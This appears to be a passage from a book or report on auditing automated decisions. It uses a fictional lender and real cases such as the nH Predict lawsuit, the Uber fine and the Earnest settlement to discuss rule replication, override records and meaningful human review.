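Risk usually changes gradually with income, so a jump at exactly $30,000 suggests that the model has copied the old minimum. Something else could explain the jump, such as a state benefit that ends at that income, but the lender can check for that.

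A smooth curve is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. Some simple models can't produce a jump, so they spread the effect of the rule over a range of incomes. A model that doesn't use income at all will give a flat line, even if it has learned the rule through rent and occupation. The lender also has to decide whether to recalculate figures that depend on income. Debt payments of $9,600 a year are 40% of a $24,000 income but 30% of a $32,000 income. If the tester changes the income and leaves the percentage alone, the file describes a person with different debts. It is best to run the test both ways.

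The lender can also compare refusals before and after the rule change, using final decisions instead of the rule log. Among applicants who earn between $25,000 and $30,000, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 90%. Suppose the lender refuses 35% of those who earn between $30,000 and $35,000. If the newly admitted group were similar, the expected number of refusals would be

600 × 0.35 = 210

with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number is 540. People with lower incomes may well be riskier, so some excess is unsurprising, but an extra 330 refusals needs an explanation. A comparison of applicants just below and just above $30,000 would be fairer, since their finances should be more alike. This test can't be run until the rule has changed, so by then the model has already refused people.

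Another approach is to train the model again with the suspect information removed. Suppose the lender trains three versions and runs each on the same 600 applicants:

| Training data | Refused out of 600 |
|---|---|
| All past decisions, including income | 540 |
| All past decisions, without income | 430 |
| Past decisions without the income rule's refusals, but including income | 240 |

Removing income discards information about risk and helps only a little, because other variables stand in for it. Removing the refusals that the rule caused makes a much larger difference, and suggests that about 300 of the 540 refusals came from the old minimum. The lender can make this comparison only if its records show which past refusals came from the rule.

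The figure of 240 is also uncertain, because the third version's training data includes no applicants with incomes below $30,000. If that version consists of decision trees, it will generally treat an income of $27,000 like the lowest incomes in its data. The lender would have to make some test loans to learn how applicants below $30,000 repay.

A test that finds nothing may be too weak. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Narrow Decision Models* by also running their tests on deliberately broken versions of their system, which must fail them. The lender could do something similar by adding an invented rule to a copy of its training data, such as refusing everyone who has lived at the same address for exactly four years. If its tests can't detect that rule in a model trained on that copy, they aren't good evidence about the income rule either. Such evidence can matter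 legally because a settlement can forbid models from replicating a rule, as one with the lender Earnest Operations does.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most serious version of this problem occurs when a prediction replaces a legal condition, as a lawsuit in the United States alleges. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies used a tool called nH Predict to end coverage of care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

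nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. The legal condition for coverage is different. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) quotes the statute, under which Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and in practice can get it only as an inpatient there. A patient may still meet that condition after the predicted number of days, or stop meeting it sooner.

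The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, regulates how the plans review whether care is necessary. The companies cite its 2023 statement that tools for these reviews help coordinate care and reduce inappropriate use. The statement supports reviewing a patient's stay, but it doesn't make a predicted length of stay a condition for coverage.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, his plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the companies admit that his records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial. They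 deny liability.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but shorter stays for other patients would have to offset an extra week for one.

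The companies reply that nH Predict is a "care support tool" for planning, and that physicians make every decision to deny coverage as medically unnecessary. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The companies say these physicians review each patient's clinical information individually.

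Even if physicians make every denial, the prediction could still affect who loses coverage. A coordinator with a target tied to the predicted number of days would have a reason to stop approving care around the predicted end date and refer the case to a physician. The physician might review the case conscientiously, but would be seeing it because of the prediction. So even if coverage often ended near the predicted date, that would not prove that the tool made the decisions. A better test would compare physicians' decisions with and without the prediction, for patients in similar condition.

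The widely quoted "90% error rate" is weak evidence about nH Predict. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, although only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 200 of every 100,000 denials would be appealed and 180 would be overturned. The other 99,800 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the company of approving any appeal that reaches the late stages so that nobody completes the process. If so, some reversals reflect a legal tactic and are weak evidence of whether the original denial was correct. A reversal also applies only to the final decision, so it doesn't establish whether the tool, the coordinator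 or the physician was at fault.

A before-and-after comparison has a similar weakness. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) cited an October 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures together with its software, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

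In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. The plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court therefore has to establish which component made the decisions and whether it was the one the contract named, which is a narrower question than whether the tool is accurate.

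The March 2026 order requires the companies to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The companies must also produce documents on coordinators' performance reviews and pay, and on their internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. They don't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. Without these, the plaintiffs would struggle to replay a case with a different prediction, so they will probably have to rely on documents, testimony and patterns across many cases. The order explicitly defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

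Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them represent other patients too. Those dates may move, because a *Scheduling Order* (2026) from September 1 extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and required both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. In a similar lawsuit against another insurer, Humana, the two sides are also arguing over whether to certify a class, and the *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case allows written arguments until December 22, 2026.

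### Keeping the rule in code

Some rules depend on facts that software can't check without a model, such as whether a letter contains a court order. Antunes and colleagues at the software company Softplan use a model to identify the facts and ordinary code to apply the rule. Their example is a public legal office that receives communications from courts and has a written scale of urgency. An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) gives at least level 3. An appeal or a payment without an injunction or sanction gives level 2, and a deadline in hours gives level 4.

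They point out that a model trained to give the urgency level directly could read every fact correctly and still combine them wrongly. In their design, the model gives a probability for each fact, and the code works out the level for every possible combination. The probability of level k is

P(u = k) = Σ P(a) P(t) P(s) · 1[R(a, t, s, d) = k]

Here u is the urgency, a is the type of act, t indicates whether there is an injunction, s indicates whether there is a sanction, and d is the deadline. R is the written scale, and the last term is 1 if R assigns level k to those facts and 0 otherwise. The sum is over all combinations of a, t and s.

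Suppose a communication calls for an appeal within 15 days, and the model assigns a 0% chance to a sanction and a 30% chance to an injunction. The code then returns a 70% chance of level 2 and a 30% chance of level 3. If the office later decides that injunctions deserve level 4, someone edits the scale, and the same communication gets a 30% chance of level 4 without any retraining. The rule still has its own version and owner. If a level turns out to be wrong, an investigator can check whether the model got a fact wrong or the scale was wrong.

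The design also keeps each answer from depending on which other questions staff ask at the same time. Antunes and colleagues consider this necessary for auditing answers one by one. In their tests, adding or removing questions changed the results by no more than rounding error.

Antunes and colleagues also have the model estimate the urgency level directly, to see how well it would do without the written scale. At the fictional lender, a comparison of this kind could reveal a difference between the written policy and what a model has absorbed. But the paper reports no results for the two versions of the urgency level. The differences it does measure concern other parts of the design:

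| Measure | Their design | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Communications sent to the correct unit of an invented organisation | 37.6% | 15.2% with keyword search |
| Agreement with an existing classifier on real legal documents | 91.2% | 90.2% with a simple word-based model |
| Prediction error at equal computing cost (lower is better) | 0.819 | 1.024 when reading each option separately |

None of these results shows that applying a rule in code is more accurate than learning it. The comparison on 9,092 real documents also measures agreement with labels from a language model already in use. If that language model misclassified some type of document, a new model would score higher by copying the mistake.

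The formula is also flawed because it multiplies the probabilities as if the facts were independent. Suppose a smudged page makes both an injunction and a sanction 50% likely, and the two always occur together. The true chance that neither is present is 50%, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The scale itself may also be wrong. Antunes and colleagues warn that if the scale doesn't match the office's practice, code will apply it "faithfully and wrongly". But people can at least read the scale and correct it.

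### When a model should replace a crude rule

Many eligibility rules, such as a minimum income, are themselves rough predictions. On this view, protecting the rule from the model means keeping the less accurate predictor.

The potential gain is real. Suppose the 600 applicants who earn between $25,000 and $30,000 have an average default risk of 12%, and the lender accepts risks below 10%. Refusing all of them looks reasonable. But a good model might find that 360 of them have an average risk of 7% and the other 240 an average of 19.5%:

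360 × 0.07 + 240 × 0.195 = 72 defaults, or 12% of 600

If all 360 are below the 10% limit, the old rule refused 360 people a month whom the lender's own risk policy would accept.

Consistency doesn't make such a rule good. The textbook chapter on automated decisions describes Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because people apply the criteria inconsistently and decisions that are arbitrary because the criteria have no good reason behind them. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but choosing this way doesn't help the team win races.

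Replacing a rule with a model is justified when the rule's only purpose is to predict the same outcome as the model and the organisation is free to change the rule. The lender can check this by asking whether it would approve an applicant with an income of $24,000 if it knew she would repay in full. If it would, the minimum income serves only to predict repayment, and a better prediction can replace it. If it would still refuse her, perhaps because she could repay only by going without food or heating, the minimum protects borrowers from hardship, and a more accurate forecast of default would not serve that purpose.

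The argument doesn't hold when a law or contract fixes the condition. A model might show that some 17-year-olds are excellent credit risks, but a lender still can't ignore a legal minimum age. Even a very accurate forecast of how long patients stay in nursing facilities would not settle whether a particular patient still needs daily skilled care. An insurer could use the forecast to decide when to review her case, as long as the decision itself depends on the statutory condition.

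Fixed rules are also predictable, and the same chapter notes that people need to know what to expect from a decision system to plan their lives. An applicant who knows that the minimum income is $25,000 can work out whether a few more hours a week would be enough. Under the invented formula with a 10% cut-off, the income she needs depends on her debts and changes whenever the lender retrains the model. More accurate predictions may be worth this uncertainty for an unsecured loan, but the uncertainty is harder to justify for a benefit that people rely on to pay their rent.

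Even where a model should replace the rule, the lender needs evidence about the people the rule excluded. It can get some from their repayment of other loans, or from a limited number of test loans below the old minimum. A model trained on the lender's past refusals can't provide that evidence, because it predicts whom the lender used to refuse. It would keep turning away most of the 360 acceptable applicants even without the rule. If the replacement model proves better than the rule, the lender can retire the rule on a stated date, record who approved the change and tell applicants that decisions now depend on their predicted risk.

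## Human overrides and sign-offs that leave no usable record

A lender that keeps its rules in code and tests its models properly can still lose track of a decision once a reviewer steps in. The reviewer may override the result of a rule or model by replacing it, or sign off on it unchanged. Either way, the file records the reviewer's name, but often nothing else that an investigator can use.

When the fictional lender's reviewers decide the 1,000 applications in the grey band, they are neither overriding nor signing off an automatic result, because the cut-offs gave none. Suppose staff also reconsider some automatic results, for example after a complaint or because a document looks odd. Each month they approve 100 of the 2,000 applicants whom the software refused at the cut-off, and refuse 80 of the 5,000 whom it approved.

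### Direction and ground

American lenders use "low-side override" for a staff decision to approve someone the system refused, and "high-side override" for a decision to refuse someone it approved. The names come from scores on which a higher number means a safer borrower. Staff at the fictional lender approved 100 of the 2,000 applicants the system refused, a low-side rate of 5%, and refused 80 of the 5,000 it approved, a high-side rate of 1.6%. A combined rate of 2.6% would hide that staff reverse refusals about three times as often as approvals.

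The direction of an override also determines what the lender can learn later, because only a low-side override results in a loan that the borrower can repay or default on.

Overrides also differ in their grounds. The OCC's 1997 guidance for bank examiners on credit scoring distinguished policy, informational and intuitional overrides:

| Ground | Example | How an investigator can check it |
|---|---|---|
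| Policy exception | The credit policy makes an exception for customers with ten years of good payments | Read the policy and the customer's payment history |
| Information the system lacked | An employer's letter explains a gap in earnings | Authenticate the letter and confirm that the model did not have the information |
| Intuition | The applicant seems dependable | Compare the results of many such overrides |

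The OCC has withdrawn the 1997 guidance, according to its April 2026 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*. The categories no longer have official standing there, but they remain useful because each calls for a different response. If staff keep making the same policy exception, the lender can write it into the rule. If they keep relying on employers' letters, it can collect that information earlier and perhaps give it to the model. Frequent intuitive overrides are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have noticed something real that she can't put into words, or she may be favouring people who resemble her.

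No reason justifies an override that breaks the law. If a reviewer approves someone below a legal minimum age, a well-completed form makes the breach easier to find but does not excuse it.

### What to record about an override

Suppose the model estimates an applicant's default risk at 12%, the cut-off is 10%, and a reviewer approves her because of an employer's letter. A structured record of the override has six fields:

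| Field | Entry in this case | What it lets an investigator conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Result replaced | Refused by the model, with its version, the 12% estimate and the 10% cut-off | The applicant would have been refused without the reviewer |
| Ground | Information the system lacked | Which standard to judge the override by |
| Evidence | The letter, with its date and file number | Whether the stated ground was true and available at the time |
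| Person | The reviewer's identity | Whether similar mistakes come from one person or many |
| Authority | The clause that lets reviewers approve risks up to 13% | Whether the reviewer had permission |
| Later outcome | Repaid, defaulted, or reversed on appeal | Whether overrides of this type work well as a group |

If the loan was a bad decision, the investigator can now separate several possible causes. If the letter was forged, the approval rested on false evidence. If it was genuine but irrelevant to the gap in earnings, that points to the reviewer's judgement. If the clause allows risks only up to 11%, she exceeded her authority, and the software should probably have stopped her. If she followed a clause that was far too generous, the policy was at fault.

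Even a sound approval at 12% risk will sometimes end in default. The outcome belongs in a separate record linked to the decision, so that nobody can improve the original reason with hindsight.

Without these fields, the file contains only "approved". Replaying the case gives a refusal, so the investigator can tell that something is missing, but not whether a reviewer overrode the model, an administrator changed the database or the software malfunctioned. A name alone identifies a person but doesn't show what she decided or why, and she may have left or may not remember the case.

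A reviewer's authority to override a decision often also depends on the direction of the override. A lender might let any reviewer refuse an automatically approved applicant but require a manager's consent to approve a refused one, since approving that applicant (a low-side override) puts the lender's money at risk. This is a sensible way to limit credit losses, but it leaves wrongly refused applicants with fewer people who can help them. If the lender recorded failed override requests, it could see how often managers turned down a reviewer who was right.

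### How unrecorded overrides distort monitoring

An unrecorded high-side override can make a faulty model look healthy. Suppose 100 of the lender's 5,000 automatic approvals each month involve forged payslips. The model gives all 5,000 an average default risk of 4%, but the real risk among the 100 is 60%. If nobody intervened, the lender should expect

4,900 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.60 = 256 defaults

instead of the 200 that the model predicts. The excess is about four standard deviations, large enough to prompt an investigation.

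Staff spot 80 of the forgeries and refuse those applicants. The lender now makes 4,920 loans and should expect 208 defaults, against a prediction of about 197. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the monitoring team concludes that the model works, but it is measuring the model and the staff together. If the lender later cuts the staff because the model seems to perform well, the 48 defaults they prevented will return. Eighty override records giving "forged payslip" as the reason would have revealed the model's weakness in the first month.

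Low-side overrides, by contrast, can make a sound model look too strict. The 100 refused applicants whom staff approve have an average predicted risk of 15%, but only six of them default. The model may overstate the risk of everyone it refuses, or its estimates may be right on average and the staff may have picked unusually safe applicants by reading their employers' letters. The lender can find out which by making a few loans to refused applicants at random, like the test loans described earlier. A default rate of about 15% among these borrowers would mean that the staff are adding information, while a rate of about 6% would mean that the model overstates risk and the staff's choices added little.

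### How they distort retraining

The same six defaults can do more damage when the lender retrains the model. Suppose the 2,000 refused applicants look much alike in the data, their true average risk is 15%, and the letters that persuaded staff are not in the training file. Only the 100 approved applicants have repayment records, so a model trained on those records will estimate a 6% default rate for people with this profile.

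Next month 2,000 similar people apply. The new model puts their risk at 6%, below the 10% cut-off, and the lender approves them all. It expects 120 defaults and gets about 300. The reviewers made good choices and the retraining worked as designed, but the data included the results of those choices but not the reasons for them.

Flagging the overrides prevents this mistake. The modellers can then leave those loans out, or add the employer's letter as an input and use the loans to learn its value. Leaving them out discards some of the few loans that show how applicants near the cut-off repay.

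When a lender trains a model on past decisions instead of on repayment, an approval based on a reviewer's intuition counts as a correct decision, with the same weight as one that followed policy. If reviewers tended to favour applicants from one town, the model can learn to do the same. The lender would then apply the reviewers' unexplained preference automatically to every applicant, and a later investigator would find the pattern in the model without finding where it came from.

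### What bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors used to treat overrides as evidence about the model. In their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases performed. They regarded a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a likely sign that the model needed revision.

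On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which does not mention overrides. The closest it comes is to say that documentation can help a bank track exceptions, and that a model that no longer performs as expected may need an "overlay" or adjustment. Unlike a reviewer's decision about one applicant, an overlay usually changes many estimates at once, for instance by adding two percentage points to every estimated risk during a recession.

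The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple rules, so a reviewer who reverses a refusal under the income rule is not overriding a model by that definition.

Because the guidance is not binding, an American bank could probably stop logging overrides without breaching it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulation B would also require the bank to give accurate reasons for denying credit, which it may be unable to do if it recorded only that a reviewer refused the application.

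International capital rules from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks worldwide, are more specific. They let some banks use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. Those banks must monitor cases in which human judgement has overridden a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. They must also track the performance of overridden ratings separately and name the staff who can approve overrides. Monitoring altered inputs matters because it covers a reviewer who changes an applicant's income from $29,500 to $30,000 to get them past the minimum.

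Article 172(3) of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to document each override and the person responsible, and then analyse how the loans performed, including those overridden by a particular person. This could reveal a reviewer whose exceptions regularly go wrong, but only after many cases. If a reviewer overrides 40 refusals a year with an average predicted default risk of 15%, six defaults are expected, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Either three or nine defaults would be unremarkable, so the bank might need several years of records to judge the reviewer fairly.

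These rules apply to ratings that banks use to calculate capital requirements, and many lenders have no such models. The rules are still a reasonable template for an override log, and a better one than the current American text.

### Evidence on whether people override well

Two field studies from 2020 support giving reviewers some discretion, though both concern earlier generations of software.

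In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, and for some families a high score makes an investigation the default, which a screener can override only with a supervisor's approval. Because of a technical fault, the software calculated some scores from wrong inputs. The researchers worked out what those scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made.

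Introducing the tool changed the screeners' decisions, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, plausibly because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. The finding doesn't establish that their decisions were right for the children, since a correct risk score isn't the same as a correct decision. The errors also were not randomly assigned.

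The study would have been impossible if the county had kept only the final decisions. The researchers also needed the score each screener saw, which is the "result replaced" field of an override record, and the data to recalculate that score.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) describe a randomised experiment with lenders who used an automated credit model. The treatment group could adjust the model's output with a slider, and the study reports better lending outcomes for that group. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the hotline study, although it tests the effect of offering the slider, not the merit of each adjustment. The slider's position records the direction and size of a change, but an investigator would need another field to learn why the lender made it.

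The 2026 meta-analysis discussed earlier, *AutoAnalysis*, is less encouraging about joint decisions in general. The difference may arise because a hotline screener or a lender often has facts that the model never received. If so, overrides based on such facts deserve more trust than those based on intuition, and an organisation can check whether that holds for its own staff only if it records the reason for each override.

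*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites older, less favorable evidence from Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies often require oversight that research suggests people can't perform reliably, and that this may give false reassurance about flawed systems. The hotline screeners caught some errors under particular conditions, but reviewers who see little except the score may not do the same.

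### What a sign-off proves

Suppose the lender now requires a reviewer to sign every refusal the model recommends. Of 1,000 recommended refusals, 50 are wrong. One reviewer signs them all without reading the files. Another reads each file, catches 30 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct refusals.

| | Refusals signed | Wrong refusals among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
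| Before any review | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Reviewer who signs everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Reviewer who reads the files | 951 | 20 | 2.1% |

An investigator cannot learn from the first reviewer's signature whether a refusal was correct, because she would have signed it either way. A sign-off is evidence that a result is correct only to the extent that the reviewer is less likely to sign a wrong result than a right one. The two reviewers' signatures look the same on any one file, so an investigator needs other evidence to know which kind of review took place.

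Some of that evidence is easy to collect. A reviewer who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day averages 72 seconds on each, including breaks. If the system's logs also show that she never opened the payslips, she can't have compared them with the application forms. Longer times are weaker evidence, since a file may stay open while she is at lunch.

The lender can also test reviewers by planting files with known mistakes and cancelling the results before they affect anyone. Suppose a reviewer signs all 20 wrong refusals in such a test. A reviewer who normally catches 14% of such mistakes would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time, so her true detection rate is probably below 14%. The lender should then give her past sign-offs very little weight and treat those cases as if only the model had decided them.

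A low override rate can't replace this test. Reviewers may reverse very few results because the model is excellent, because they aren't looking, or because their manager discourages reversals. The same problem arises when people approve the actions of AI agents, since the log can fill up with approvals given without thought.

### The Uber fine and the committee's report

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under that law. According to the authority's statement, reproduced in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were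 suspended. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers when software made these decisions.

The CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* explains the central finding. The deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human intervened at all, so the case did not involve a person who signed off without looking.

Uber disputes part of this account. In a news report published by Euronext, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. A record of the reviewer's identity, the time, the evidence she saw and what she decided could show, years later, whether a person reviewed a particular deactivation. If a name was added by default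 to every deactivation, its presence would not show that anyone had reviewed the case.

A company might try to avoid such a fine cheaply by hiring people to click "confirm". The UK Parliament's human rights committee rejected that approach in September 2026. In a press release reprinted as Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it said that merely having a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and called for stronger rules on automated decisions. As Crick summarises the committee's reasoning, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a British government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

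An organisation can record each of these conditions by storing which documents the reviewer could see, whether she formed a view before seeing the model's result, which changes her account allowed and how long she had. Meeting all of these conditions doesn't prove that she thought carefully, but the absence of any one can show that she had no real chance to.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepts recruitment processes in which people make the final decision about each candidate. It does not count helping to design a scoring model as taking part in the model's decisions, and it requires involvement to extend to every candidate, not just those with high scores. By that standard, the fictional lender's reviewers are meaningfully involved in the 1,000 grey-band decisions but not in the 2,000 automatic refusals at the cut-off.

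### Why the signer may still get the blame

A reviewer who signs off on a decision can be blamed for it even if the signature proves nothing about how the decision was made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator, who had little control over what happened, takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

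One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators reasonably took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and they later received much of the blame. A reviewer who sees "income verified" on her screen can be in a similar position if the software sets that label whenever someone uploads a document, even if nobody has read it.

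Douer and Meyer have tried to measure how much a person really contributes. In simplified form, their measure of human responsibility is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final decision, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the decision that remains once one knows what the system recommended. Suppose the system recommends refusal half the time. If the reviewer always agrees, nothing remains uncertain and the ratio is 0. If she reverses 10% of the recommendations in each direction, it is about 0.47. If her decisions bear no relation to the recommendations, it is 1.

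This measures a reviewer's influence, not how carefully they review. A reviewer who reverses one recommendation in ten at random also scores 0.47. One who studies every file and agrees with every recommendation scores 0, as does one who never opens the files.

*Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2021) describes two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. Participants' sense of responsibility correlated strongly with the theoretical values of their responsibility. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

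Outsiders may judge a reviewer's influence less accurately than she does. In the invented failures described earlier, people shifted responsibility from an AI to its human teammate. If people judge real failures the same way, customers, managers and courts may hold a reviewer responsible even when she correctly feels that she had little influence.

Companies can pass blame down a chain of contracts before it reaches the human reviewer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises powerful technology companies' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The same argument applies when an organisation passes the blame to a reviewer who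 can neither inspect the model nor change the cut-off. The committee's proposals are recommendations to the government and do not yet change anyone's liability.

A reviewer is still responsible for failing to check the income on the form against the payslip if that was her job and she had the payslip, the authority to act and enough time. A record of whether these conditions were met protects reviewers who lacked them. It also makes it harder for other reviewers to blame the software.

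### Do reason codes produce false reasons?

Many people who have filled in such forms will object to this recording. Staff under pressure pick whichever code lets them close the form. A drop-down menu, like the one in the Earnest Operations settlement, can also force reviewers to file a real reason under a category that doesn't fit. And if every override means a form and a possible argument with a manager, reviewers may stop correcting mistakes they can plainly see.

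Reviewers can record false reasons without lying. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. A reviewer who writes "stable employment" may likewise be sincere but wrong about what influenced her decision.

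An investigator should therefore treat a reason code as a claim about the case, not as a report of the reviewer's thinking. If the code is "The employer's letter explains the gap", whether the override has a valid ground depends on whether the letter exists and explains the gap, not on what persuaded the reviewer. This also makes the evidence field more useful than the code, because an investigator can use it to check the claim.

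The lender can measure how unreliable its override codes are. Suppose staff chose "income confirmed by document" for 210 overrides last month, and auditors find no document in 15 of a random sample of 50. The estimated share of false codes is 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The lender can also randomize the order of the menu. If staff choose a code 60% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes last, its position is influencing many of the entries, which makes them unsuitable for retraining a model.

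A harder problem is that recording overrides can discourage reviewers from making good ones. A reviewer with 60 files to finish in seven hours has seven minutes for each. If an override form takes ten minutes and a sign-off takes ten seconds, she has a strong reason to accept the model's recommendation. The override rate will fall, and the lender may conclude that the model has improved. The Allegheny screeners sometimes rejected wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so extra steps don't stop all good overrides, but the study doesn't show how many the requirement prevented.

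Shortening the form helps, and so does making agreement take slightly more effort. The lender could ask for one code and one document for each override and for a random 5% of sign-offs. Managers should also allow time for overrides when they set targets.

The menu of override reasons should include intuition. Otherwise, a reviewer who doubts the model's decision but can't explain why must either invent a reason or suppress the doubt. The lender can limit its risk by capping approvals based on intuition, say at 20 a month, and judging them as a group. Over a year there would be 240. If their average predicted risk is 12% and the model's estimates are accurate for similar applicants, about 29 should default, with a standard deviation of five. If only 18 do, the reviewers are probably noticing something that the model doesn't account for, and it is worth asking them what they look for. If 29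 do, their intuition has not helped them choose safer borrowers, and the lender can reasonably stop accepting it as a reason.

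## The Earnest Operations settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, an American student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it decides on loans. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation and end the investigation. The case is a useful test of the preceding ideas because the allegations cover rules, models and human underwriters (the staff who assess loan applications) at a single lender.

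An assurance of discontinuance is a written undertaking that the state's Attorney General may accept instead of suing. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice*, the statute that governs such agreements, she can reopen the matter at any time. If she later takes the company to court, evidence that it broke the agreement counts as proof of a violation unless the company rebuts it. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) wrongly reports that the Attorney General sued Earnest, and Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, wrongly writes that Earnest neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

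### How Earnest decided on loans

Earnest offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020, refinancing of existing student loans from 2015, and new student loans from 2019. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that applications generally went through three stages, with different models in use at different times:

1. At "prescreen decline", knock-out rules refused applicants who did not meet Earnest's basic conditions.
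2. At "quick decline", Earnest applied further knock-out rules.
3. At "risk score", a model's score led to a recommendation on whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override approvals and prices at their discretion.

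### The immigration-status rule

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically refused non-citizens without a green card (US permanent residence). The rule ran at the prescreen stage, before applicants submitted a full application.

These refusals are the easiest to attribute. If the record shows the applicant's immigration status and when and at what stage Earnest refused her, an investigator can conclude that the rule caused the refusal, unless she also failed another prescreen rule. The software applied the rule as Earnest intended, so any fault was in the policy. But because Earnest had not assessed her ability to repay, the investigator can't establish whether she would otherwise have got a loan.

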